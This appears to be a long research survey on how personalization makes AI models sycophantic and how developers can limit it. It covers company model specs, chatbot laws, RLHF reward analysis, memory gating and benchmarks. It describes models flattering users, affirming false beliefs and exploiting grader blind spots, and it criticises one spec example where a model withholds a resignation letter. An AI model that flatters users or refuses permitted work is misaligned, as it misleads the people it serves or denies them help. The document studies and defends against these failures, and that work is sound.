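| Guideline | Also the user, even implicitly, for example through past behaviour | A warm, professional tone |

For personalization, the line between the last two levels matters most. OpenAI promises that in its own consumer products, customization and personalization will never override any rule above the guideline level. (It encourages other companies that use its models to do the same but doesn't require it.) So if ChatGPT infers from Mara's thank-yous that she likes praise, it is allowed to become chattier or warmer but not to start flattering her.

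OpenAI's wording is ambiguous about whether a user can ask for flattery outright. A standing instruction to praise every draft is a form of customization, which supposedly can't change the rule on sycophancy, but it is also an explicit instruction from the user, which can. Treating it as an explicit instruction fits the rest of the document better, because OpenAI says elsewhere that its rule on objectivity sits at user level so that people can customize the viewpoint they get.

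On that reading, the Model Spec relies on something close to the test of informed choice. Mara can turn off candour herself, but software can't turn it off based on a guess about what she wants. The weakness is that her instruction must be explicit but need not be informed. If she types "stop criticizing my writing" after a bad evening, she meets the requirement without considering what a year of automatic praise would do to her drafts.

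### The revision of October 2026

After smaller updates in December 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that models need to understand people's values as well as their instructions so they can use good judgment where no instruction applies. The new text groups its rules under faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new Model Spec also drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds a subsection on how memories and past conversations should inform the model's view of what people want.

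The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec seems to keep the limit on personalization. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an earlier version and found the red-line principles, which contain this limit, unchanged. Users can still explicitly override user-level rules, and guidelines are still weak defaults. According to his summary of the new guidance on context, the model should use a person's history but not overgeneralize from it or let it override the details of a request. For example, a vegetarian who asks for a beef recipe for her father's birthday should get one.

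In the most relevant new passage, OpenAI warns that a model built to win immediate approval will fail its users, and that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines their agency. OpenAI therefore says the model should consider how a user might respond if given missing information or a chance to think, and raise this when appropriate. It should not treat its guess about the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might regret.

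This approach uses reflective endorsement to decide when the model should speak up, and leaves the final choice to the user. It works well for the email. The gambler is harder, because his promise to stop betting is a decision rather than a prediction, and on Saturday he makes the opposite decision. The passage doesn't settle which of the two the model should follow. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they teach little about difficult cases.

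An example in the 2025 version shows how this kind of concern can go too far. A user frustrated at missing promotions asks for a resignation letter, and in OpenAI's approved answer the model holds off on drafting it because the user had earlier mentioned saving for a house. Reminding the user of that goal is useful, but the model could have done so and still written the letter, which does no harm until someone sends it.

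### Anthropic's appeal to reflection

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version) gives reflective endorsement a more direct role. It says Claude should not be sycophantic or encourage reliance on itself when this isn't in the person's interest, and that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply supply it. The case is different if they have said they want to become a better programmer.

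Anthropic similarly wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. This is close to the psychologists' distinction between wanting and liking. Anthropic also calls paternalism and moralizing disrespectful, so Claude isn't supposed to lecture Mara about going to bed.

This is hard for the model, which has to infer what Mara would endorse from what she has said. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, object that Anthropic leaves its ethical terms undefined, and they recommend tying them to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That could help with the house-hunter, since human rights law covers discrimination extensively, but it would help less in deciding how gently to review a short story.

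### The two documents on the same points

The table compares OpenAI's text from October 2025 with Anthropic's from January 2026. The last column gives the test that seems to matter most.

| Point | OpenAI | Anthropic | Main test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Style | Tone, length and formatting are guidelines, so a user's history can change them | Users can ask for changes such as swearing or harsh feedback | Informed choice |
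| Facts | The facts stay the same whatever view the user expresses | Claude should state clear facts plainly, even unwelcome ones | Truth |
| Values | Balance by default, another viewpoint on request, no support for hatred or violent extremism | Balance by default, and answers within a religious framework if the context makes that clear | Informed choice, then harm to others |
| Praise | Constructive feedback, unless the user explicitly asks for something else | No flattery or white lies | Truth |
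| Companionship | Nothing that undermines the user's human relationships, whatever the user asks | Emotional support, with concern for the person's other sources of support | The user's welfare |

One of OpenAI's examples about facts involves a user who believes the Earth is flat. The model explains the evidence against this. When the user rejects it outright, the approved reply repeats that scientists disagree with the user and adds that the model isn't there to persuade anyone.

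Another of OpenAI's examples is more doubtful. Late in a long conversation, a frustrated user says they don't want to hear about both sides, and the model agrees to frame things from the user's perspective from then on. This is reasonable if the topic is rent control, but not if it is whether vaccines cause autism. The example doesn't give the topic, so the model has to judge whether the question has two reasonable sides before it drops one.

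Both companies' rules also cover the truthful sycophant, which says nothing false but picks its facts to please. Anthropic counts creating a false impression through selective framing as deception. OpenAI's rule against lying also forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. An assistant that told Mara only about patients who recovered while taking antibiotics would break both rules. However, an explicit instruction can override OpenAI's user-level rule, whereas Anthropic treats honesty as nearly absolute.

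Suppose Mara tells ChatGPT to assume from now on that antibiotics cure the flu. This could plausibly override the honesty rule, but the medical advice rule is set at developer level, so she can't override it. The model should still give her information and suggest a doctor where appropriate, without definitively recommending a drug. This gives her some indirect protection, which she would not have if the false belief were about car engines.

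OpenAI illustrates how a model should give praise with a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. In the good answer, the model says it enjoyed the poem and mentions that it doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables, while the bad answer contains only compliments. Users can also ask for the opposite of flattery. When a short, balding professor asks for a roast, the model should provide one.

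OpenAI's rules on hostility follow the harm test fairly closely. If a user wants an advertisement for a roommate that says "no white people", the model should write the advertisement without that line, but it may include "no parents". Under a root-level rule on fairness, the model also should not favour people by protected traits when it helps users make decisions. So even if the house-hunter never asks for anything hateful, his contempt should not influence which streets the model recommends.

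The rule on delusions is also at root level. The model should acknowledge how the user feels without affirming an ungrounded belief that could cause distress. In one example, a user says that newscasters can read their thoughts. If the user is distressed, the model should say that stress can produce such experiences and suggest seeing a clinician. If the user isn't distressed, the model says in the approved reply that "it really seems like you've noticed a strong link" and then asks about times when the newscasters didn't match the user's thoughts. The question is good, but the opening comes uncomfortably close to agreeing with the delusion, and a person in a delusional state might remember only that part.

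OpenAI bars any companionship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human relationships, so the widower can't switch this rule off. The model may tell a lonely user that it is there to talk, but not that talking to them makes it happy. It is less clear whether the model may call the widower darling, because OpenAI forbids it to escalate closeness on its own initiative, and he has asked. The model would have to judge whether the endearment was comforting him or replacing his daughter. Under a separate rule, the model should say goodbye when users sign off. Even asking "Is there anything else I can help you with?" violates this rule, which is much stricter than the standard most of the companion apps met.

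It is odd that a user can waive the rule on flattery but not the rule on relationships. OpenAI may think isolation is harder to undo, which is plausible. But flattery can affect other people too. If Mara's assistant always takes her side, her sister, who never agreed to the setting, may wait longer for an apology.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in December 2025 the company added principles that further protect users aged 13 to 17. With these users, the model must not engage in sexualized or violent immersive role-play or help hide harmful behaviour, and it must encourage the involvement of parents and other trusted adults when serious risks arise. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified what kinds of relationship a model may have with a teenager.

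### Companion-chatbot laws

Laws differ from these documents in that a company can't revise them when it likes. California and New York both passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. As enacted, they require the following:

| | California's SB 243 | New York's AI companion law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Covers | Chatbots with humanlike, adaptive answers that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue |
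| Disclosure | A notice that the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human | A notice that the user is not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours |
| Self-harm | A published protocol, including referral to crisis services | A protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services |
| Minors | For known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit material | No separate rules |
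| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it could well cover a general assistant with a memory. It excludes customer-service bots and some game characters and voice-controlled speakers. New York's definition depends on what the system is designed to do, including keeping a user's preferences to personalize the interaction. Personalization therefore helps determine whether New York's law applies, but the law does not limit which preferences a covered system may adopt.

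An assistant could therefore agree with Mara about antibiotics, praise every draft and keep talking with her until two in the morning without breaking either statute, as long as it gave the notices and had a protocol for self-harm. The notices would give the widower no new information, since he already knows that he isn't talking to a person. They probably wouldn't protect Mara from flattery either, because AI labels made little difference to its influence in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

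Lawmakers have considered going further. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required operators to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed this before the final vote. Washington's HB 2225, as introduced in January 2026, addressed flattery directly, but only for minors. Its list of manipulative techniques included excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use.

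The European Union's AI Act has a broader rule, which bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that learned to encourage gambling in people with heavy debts might fall under this ban, but Mara's undeserved praise almost certainly would not.

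There are good reasons for the gap. A regulator can check fairly easily whether a notice appeared or a company published a protocol. To check whether an assistant agreed too readily, the regulator would have to decide what it should have said. A law against affirming false beliefs would require the state to decide which beliefs are false, and in the United States it would probably face a serious free-speech challenge. Praise aimed at keeping children online is easier to regulate, because a legislator can object to its purpose without ruling on anyone's opinions.

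Lawsuits may produce limits that the statutes lack. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Texas filed its own suit on 23 October. The claims are allegations and create no new duties for OpenAI unless a court rules for the states or the company accepts terms in a settlement.

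## Training an assistant to stop at the limit

A company can forbid flattery in a published document and still train a model that flatters. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) cite OpenAI's explanation that the training had put too much weight on short-term signals of what people prefer. They also work out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic.

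### How training enlarges a small lead

RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards answers that a reward model scores highly, while penalizing it for moving too far from its starting point. If the training works perfectly, the finished model's probabilities follow

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y))

where π_base is the starting model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the training. In other words, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

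In a made-up example, the starting model agrees with Mara about antibiotics 20% of the time, and agreeing answers score one point higher than correcting ones. Training at β = 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the model agrees 40% of the time. At β = 2, it agrees 65% of the time. If the starting model had agreed only 0.1% of the time, training at β = 2 would raise that to 0.7%. As with Context Steering, the method has little agreement to amplify when the model already gives the correct answer almost every time.

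The average reward doesn't always determine whether training makes agreement more or less common. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 3. Agreeing answers average 0.3. Light training (β = 0.5) lowers agreement from 20% to 17%, but stronger training (β = 2) raises it to 58% because it shifts so much probability to the charming answers. A developer who checked the model after light training could see sycophancy falling and wrongly expect it to keep falling.

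An agreeing answer's lead in reward over a correcting one comes from people's choices. If the reward model fits those choices exactly, the effect of light training depends on the average log-odds of people choosing the agreeing answer. A simple majority for agreement is not enough to make the reward favour it. If people choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative and the reward favours correction.

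Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, without testing it, that rewards favor sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Someone who holds a misconception tends to prefer the answer that repeats it. A personal reward model gives one person both roles by design, so Mara asks about the flu and also judges which answer is better.

To see how often reward models score agreement above correction, they took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or unfounded objection. For each one they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the top-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made the model agree more often on those prompts and less often on the rest. The same reward model can therefore correct some misconceptions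 and reinforce others.

### Kind-sounding criteria

A developer can replace human raters with a language model that scores answers against written criteria, but this can also introduce a preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They had Claude Opus write scoring criteria for each value without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria still called for it, such as those for social harmony, which rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second set of criteria that favoured its opposite.

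The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately on each of the 40 sets. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for the models trained on the opposites, a gap of 2.95 points. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.89%, so about two points of the gap came from stressing the values and one from suppressing them. The gap grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500, and was still widening when training ended. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points.

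The average effect is small, even though the researchers chose the values to produce it. When they tried 20 random values, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment is better evidence that training can go wrong in this way than of how often it does. It also suggests the easy precaution of reading the criteria before training on them. Criteria for supportiveness could reward kind wording and penalize endorsing false claims.

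### A personal reward with a shared cost

Better criteria won't remove Mara's taste for praise from a personal reward, because her own choices put it there. A developer could instead leave her reward alone and set a cost against it that is the same for everyone:

maximize the average of rᵢ(x, y), subject to the average of c(x, y) ≤ κ

The reward rᵢ depends on the user i. The cost c, which measures something like undeserved praise or agreement with a false claim, does not. The developer chooses the bound κ. A closely related method turns the bound into a penalty with weight μ:

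maximize rᵢ(x, y) − μ · c(x, y)

A novelist might want praise for a chapter with a serious flaw. The assistant could flatter her, point out the flaw warmly, or point it out coldly. The numbers in this table are invented, and the last three columns give the reward minus the penalty.

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Score at μ = 0 | Score at μ = 1 | Score at μ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
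| Flattery | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −3.1 |
| Warm frankness | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Coldness | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Without a penalty, flattery scores highest. Frankness scores higher than flattery when 0.7 − 0.1μ is greater than 0.9 − 0.8μ, which happens when μ is above about 0.29. It scores higher than coldness only when 0.7 − 0.1μ is greater than 0.3, so μ must also stay below 4. With a heavier penalty, the assistant would give up warmth altogether to avoid the small risk that the novelist takes it for approval. She would hear about the flaw but get none of the encouragement she wanted.

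Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false claims. It applies only where the user's claim is false and the reward would otherwise push the model towards agreeing. In the first example about antibiotics, where agreement has a one-point lead, the penalty is one point and the model goes back to agreeing 20% of the time. Training then no longer makes sycophancy worse, but the starting model's sycophancy remains. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model with it.

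### Why a cap can work better than a penalty

A fixed penalty gives the least protection to the people who most want flattery. Suppose another novelist's choices give flattery a reward of 2 instead of 0.9. Then μ must exceed about 1.86 for frankness to score highest. If the reward for flattery is 3.5 or more, no penalty makes frankness score highest, because any μ large enough to put flattery below frankness also makes coldness score at least as well as frankness. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone with a reward of 3.5 for flattery and 0.7 for frankness picks flattery about 94% of the time, and some users probably have tastes that strong.

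A cap on the cost of each answer avoids this. A cap of 0.5 rules out flattery however much the novelist likes it, so the assistant chooses frankness, which has the highest reward of the remaining answers. The cap has to apply to each answer separately, because if only the average cost had to stay at or below 0.45, the assistant could flatter her about half of her chapters and be frank about the others.

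In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue that a system should first remove answers that break a constraint, such as one on privacy or deception, and then pick the remaining answer that best fits the user's softer preferences. Their reason is that some failings should not be offset by other strengths, so a false answer shouldn't become acceptable because the user finds it reassuring. If no answer passes, the assistant can ask a question, admit uncertainty or refuse.

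They also prove that the cost must depend on context, such as what a novelist plans to do with a chapter. Suppose she shows the assistant one chapter she wrote for fun and another she is about to send to publishers. If the reward and cost of uncritical praise are the same for both chapters, and those of frank criticism are too, no choice of weights can select praise for the first chapter and criticism for the second.

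Zhou and colleagues offer a framework without experiments, and they concede that broad constraints could make an assistant refuse harmless requests. A cap also treats answers just above and just below the limit very differently, which is awkward when the capped quantity is only an estimate. It seems sensible for developers to cap harm to others and clearly false claims, but to discourage undeserved praise with a penalty that a user could knowingly lower.

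### What memory stores and retrieves

Developers can also set limits without retraining the model by controlling what it reads about the user, starting with what memory stores. Zhou and colleagues would let a system readily use preferences about tone, length, format and terminology. They want stronger consent, deletion rights and limits for health information, signs of vulnerability, predictions about emotional states, and guesses about politics or religion. Like Claude's default filter for sensitive topics, these safeguards would miss a false belief about car engines.

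In experiments by Bensal and colleagues, memory systems often saved a user's mistake without the correction. This suggests another rule, which is to store the two together. Mara's entry could read "Thinks antibiotics cured her flu; has had an explanation of why they don't work on viruses." The system could also label each entry as a taste, a belief or a habit, so that later software could treat them differently, though this is untested.

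The next step is deciding which memories to retrieve. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophantic failures across six models averaged 19.3% without memory and roughly twice that with it. The rate rose from 2.5% to about 8% for GPT-5.1, and from 30.5% to as much as 90% for Qwen-3-8B.

Memory systems usually retrieve the entries whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. The researchers' remedy is MemGate, a small network between the memory and the language model. It compares the question with each candidate entry, shrinks the parts of the entry's embedding that seem unsuitable for that question, and then measures the similarity. They trained it on 1,640 artificial examples, each pairing a question with one suitable and one unsuitable memory.

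In an agent called OpenClaw running on GPT-4o-mini, MemGate cut the rate at which memories influenced unrelated tasks from 27.0% to 3.5%. The agent's score on a test of long-term memory rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8, so it could still use its memory. Zhang and colleagues also report that MemGate consistently reduced sycophancy.

A gate is easiest to justify when a memory has nothing to do with the question. It should keep out Mara's wish for praise when she asks for train times. Gating her belief about antibiotics is harder to justify, because the belief bears directly on her flu and the assistant has to read it to accommodate it. When a question calls for correction, Bhattacharjee and colleagues list gating the profile, leaving it out, and summarizing it differently as options. For Mara, a summary that marks the belief as mistaken seems best.

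### Shorter profiles

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, built a system that decides how much of a user's history to show the model. It starts with an empty profile and adds one record at a time until another no longer seems worth its length. For some questions it adds none. The researchers tested it on six tasks, including tagging films, predicting product ratings and writing headlines in a user's style.

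The system scored 3.51 points higher than the strongest rival on a combined quality scale where its own score was 100, and its profiles were 43.6% shorter. Profiles of a fixed length did best with five records. With ten, quality fell by 0.8 points, and the share of cases in which the profile did worse than no profile rose from 23.2% to 31.7%. Developers can therefore sometimes limit personalization without giving up quality.

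But a short profile isn't necessarily a safe one. Liu and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, and their system also has a distinctiveness objective, which gives a record extra credit for helping more than similar records from other users would. Such a system might drop Mara's preference for short answers, which many people share, and keep her view of antibiotics. Her mistaken beliefs would then make up a larger share of the profile.

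### Matching values to the question

A system can also choose among a user's values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used answers to a 57-item questionnaire that measures how much a person cares about each of 19 values, such as tradition, achievement or concern for others. When a question arrives, a language model rates the relevance of each value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then computes

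s_v = u_v · r_v

where u_v is how much the user cares about value v compared with their own average, and r_v is its relevance. The prompt names the two values with the highest scores, along with relevant values that the user cares little about. If no value is relevant, as with a purely factual question, the system leaves the answer alone.

They tested this on dilemmas in which two values conflict, using Llama 3.1 8B and 152 real value profiles. The match in the table is a rank correlation between the user's priorities and those a language model found in the answer. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

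| What the model had to work with | Match with the user's values | Logical quality, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Only the values that fit the question | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Those values, plus steering of the model's activations | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Those values, plus added parameters trained for each value | 0.522 | 3.41 |

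Naming a few relevant values worked better than supplying all 19 and did less harm to the reasoning. Adding demographic details made almost no difference. The scores measure how well an answer fits the user, so an answer that indulged a user's worst priority could score well. The relevance step is more useful for setting limits because it can switch personalization off. It should do so when Mara asks whether flu is a virus, but it might not when she asks whether to see a doctor, because that question involves her safety as well as the facts.

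### Rewards with named parts

An ordinary reward model gives a single score, and it is hard to tell what produced it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that adds up weighted scores for separate behaviours, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 of these behaviours, and used 89 in their experiments. To set the weights, they had each of three open models rank candidate answers with the constitution as a guide, then fitted the weights to the rankings.

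The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for one model, Gemma 3 12B, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. Because the weight had a name, the researchers could see and correct the problem.

The researchers raised the penalty on sycophancy, picked the highest-scoring candidate answer for each training prompt, and trained the model on those answers. To test the correction, they asked the model to rate the same text twice, once as a user who said they liked it and once as a user who said they disliked it. An assistant with a stable opinion would give the same rating both times. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models. It also shrank for written arguments, even though the training texts were poems and mathematical solutions. The gap didn't disappear, partly because the grader sometimes gave a more sycophantic answer a lower sycophancy score.

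This reward was the same for everyone, but it is close in form to the personal rewards of Shenfeld and colleagues, which give each user their own weights on shared base functions. A developer could combine the two by letting Mara's choices set her weights on brevity and warmth, while a fixed rule prevents her weight on sycophancy from ever being positive. Gaebler and colleagues tried such a rule on their general reward and got similar results, but didn't test personal weights.

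Building a reward from named behaviours may also keep out preferences that aren't among them. When the researchers added gender bias to the training choices, models trained with ordinary reward models gave more stereotyped job recommendations, while those trained with the named behaviours changed little. The named behaviours included unequal treatment, but none of them could record which sex an answer favoured. Similarly, leaving medical opinions out of the named behaviours would make Mara's view of antibiotics harder for the reward to learn, though it could still learn some of it through a related behaviour.

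The main uncertainty is what happens under stronger training. Gaebler and colleagues selected answers from a fixed pool. A model that generates new answers throughout training has more chances to produce flattery that the grader misses.

### How far the answer leans on the profile

A developer can also limit personalization while the model writes. One way is to use the λ in Context Steering, which could vary with the task. It might be high when Mara wants a review in her own voice. When she asks a medical question, it might be −1, which removes the profile's influence. The closest evidence on the drawbacks of stronger personalization comes from the value profiles. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh used activation steering as well as the prompt, answers fitted users' values better but were less well reasoned.

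Another approach is to write several answers, discard those whose cost is above the cap, and keep the one with the highest personal reward. This needs no retraining, but it relies heavily on the detector that estimates the cost, and generating more candidates can weaken the limit. Suppose half of the candidates are flattering and the detector misses 1% of those. The chance that at least one flattering answer gets through is about 2% with four candidates and 39% with 100. For a user who loves praise, that answer will probably have the highest reward.

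### Who decides what counts as a cost

All the methods that use a cost signal need someone to label the cost. For films, much of that labeling has already been done. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCRS*, trained a recommender to respect individual sensitivities, such as a fear of needles, by looking up each film in parental guides and a public database of content warnings. SafeCRS reduced violations by up to 96.5% compared with the system that otherwise gave the best recommendations. They warn that strict constraints can push a model to extremes of unsafe recommendations or excessive refusal, so they scale the relevance and safety rewards separately before adding them. This way of labeling doesn't extend to judging whether praise for a new chapter is deserved, because no such database can supply that label.

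An AI grader can fill the gap, but even an accurate one can penalize many acceptable answers. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 answers are inappropriately agreeable, and a grader is right 92% of the time on both good and bad answers, roughly the overall accuracy of the one Bhattacharjee and colleagues used. It would catch 46 of the 50 but wrongly flag 76 of the other 950, so more than half of its penalties would fall on acceptable answers.

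Those mistakes may affect some users more than others. A grader could treat the Catholic's doctrine or the palaeontologist's hypothesis as a harmful belief just because few people hold it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a possible sign of this bias. They told an AI judge to score only the reasoning, not the position an answer took, but it still gave lower marks to answers that served personal priorities, such as power and status, than to answers that served social ones. The most strongly personalized answers averaged 3.41 out of 5 from the AI judge and 3.88 from people. Answers without personalization got closer scores, 3.97 from the judge and 4.10 from people. Since people also gave the personalized answers slightly lower marks, some of the reasoning may have been weaker.

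The best protection is to define the penalty narrowly. A penalty for agreeing with settled falsehoods would apply to the claim that antibiotics treat flu, but not to views on prayer or prison abolition. For reviews and verdicts, a grader can sometimes avoid judging the user's opinion. Gaebler and colleagues scored sycophancy by removing the opinion from the prompt and checking whether the model's assessment changed. That test would work well for the novelist's chapter but would be wrong for the Catholic, who has good reason to want a different answer than a stranger would get.

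A developer also has to choose to include a safety constraint. *One Adapts to Any* acknowledges that in its personalized reward model, safety constraints "are not explicitly enforced". Its training gives extra weight to users whose preferences are hardest to learn, which is fair to people other methods serve badly. But some users' preferences may be hard to learn because their beliefs are extreme, so the lack of a constraint matters more.

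The test it uses gives no reason to add one. The test measures how accurately the model predicts people's choices, so a model would score worse if it didn't predict that Mara would choose flattery. Keeping the cost separate from the reward avoids this conflict, because the reward model can predict that she would choose the flattering review and the cost can still stop the assistant from writing it.

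## Checking whether the limit holds

A cap or a memory filter that seems sound in design can still fail in the finished product, so a developer has to test the assistant that people will use. Models sometimes agree with false claims even when they know nothing about the user, so the test has to measure how much personalization adds to that agreement.

### One question, three profiles

The basic check is to ask the assistant the same question with no profile, with the user's own profile and with a stranger's. Suppose a developer does this with messages in which users state false beliefs, as Mara does about antibiotics, and measures how often the assistant inappropriately agrees. In this invented example, it does so 20% of the time with no profile, 27% with the user's own and 24% with a stranger's.

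The user's profile adds 7 points and a stranger's adds 4, so 4 of the 7 come from having any profile in the prompt, or from the accompanying instruction to personalize. The other 3 come from the profile being this user's own.

The split matters because the two parts need different remedies. Rewording the instruction might remove the 4 points, while removing the 3 points requires changing the profile itself, such as by marking Mara's belief as mistaken. Developers can't assume they know the split in advance, since a stranger's profile had almost no effect in the Meta test, whereas Jain and colleagues suspected that the instruction caused much of the damage.

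The choice of stranger also matters. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 questions that had drawn sycophantic answers and tested each with 20 different profiles. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three quarters of the profiles produced sycophancy. Only 5.5% depended on a few particular profiles. When the preference stated in a profile was reversed, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. The models would apparently agree with almost anyone, and the stated preference determined which side they took.

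The check will wrongly show that Mara's identity makes no difference if the stranger also believes that antibiotics cure the flu, and it will exaggerate the difference if the stranger is a pharmacist who has written about the misuse of antibiotics. The best strangers have no recorded view on the question, and using several makes the result less dependent on any one.

The check also needs many questions. If the answers are independent, a gap between 20% and 27% is twice its standard error at about 300 questions per condition, while a gap between 24% and 27% requires about 1,700. A developer who tries 50 questions will learn almost nothing about the 3-point gap.

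### The reverse check

The developer also has to repeat the check with true claims and count how often the assistant contradicts them, because an assistant that contradicted everyone would never agree with a false claim. For Mara, a good test is the true claim that antibiotics treat strep throat. An assistant that has learned to distrust her on antibiotics might correct her anyway.

The table extends the invented example, with a last row for an assistant that the developer has retrained to challenge users more.

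| Profile in the prompt | Agrees with a false claim | Contradicts a true claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 5% |
| A stranger's | 24% | 5% |
| The user's | 27% | 4% |
| The user's, after retraining | 15% | 19% |

If half of what users say is true, the retraining has raised the assistant's overall error rate from 15.5% to 17%, although it appears to have clearly improved how the assistant handles false claims. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the subject, since wrongly endorsing a drug can do more harm than wrongly questioning one.

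### Preferences that turn up in the wrong place

Most published test suites check more broadly for personal information that affects answers where it doesn't belong. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for irrelevant personal details, near-identical answers to different questions, and sycophancy, using 1,700 items built around 20 users with long conversation histories. It evaluates six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without memory and with four memory systems. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%, depending on the model and memory system.

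The overall score gives the three failings equal weight, so only a third of it concerns sycophancy. The sycophancy items are the most useful for checking a limit. Some contain a factual error related to the user's profile. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting these errors without memory, and between 38 and 44 with memory. Other items invite the model to take the user's side in a moral or social dilemma. On these, its score fell from 83 without memory to between 43 and 51 with memory.

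Memory systems that summarize users in more detail tended to do worse on OP-Bench than simple retrieval of past text. In a separate test of recall with GPT-4o-mini, MemOS did best by far, answering 78% of questions about past conversations correctly, compared with 49% for simple retrieval. But it lowered that model's OP-Bench score by 49.6%, while simple retrieval lowered it by 32.7%. A developer who chose a memory system for its recall alone could easily make the limit harder to keep. OP-Bench didn't test models with a stranger's memories, so it can't show how much of the damage came from the user's own.

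Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, looked for the cause. They used two existing test sets with 690 items and 3,557 stored preferences, each labelled as one to apply or suppress in that context. A taste for jokes, for example, should not affect a letter to the tax office. They first asked four open models only to label the preferences, and then only to write the answer. GPT-5.4 scored how strongly the unsuitable preferences showed in each answer, from 1 to 10. The table gives the results for the larger test set, BenchPreS.

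| Model | Unsuitable preferences labelled correctly | Leakage when the model only answers | Leakage when a separate step decides first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 8B | 84% | 9.33 | 2.71 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 79% | 9.04 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91% | 9.51 | 1.84 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 9.44 | 1.06 |

Gemma could identify almost every preference that it should leave out, yet nearly all of them showed up when it wrote the answer. To find out why, Jang and colleagues developed a method called ABIDE, which reads a score for each preference directly from the model's probabilities:

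s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress)

They compared a prompt that asked only for the decisions with one that also asked for an answer afterwards. Asking for an answer raised s for both suitable and unsuitable preferences. In the 14-billion-parameter Ministral on BenchPreS, the average rise was 2.4, which multiplies the odds of applying a preference by about 11. The models still ranked suitable preferences above unsuitable ones about as well as before. Asking for a fixed sentence instead of an answer had no comparable effect.

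This suggests two fixes. One is to measure the average rise and subtract it from s before the model decides. For the same Ministral model, this increased the share of unsuitable preferences it rejected from 62% to 85%. The other is to make the decisions in a separate step and give them to the model as instructions, as in the last column of the table. This worked less well on the other test set, RPEval, where leakage stayed between 4.5 and 6.2.

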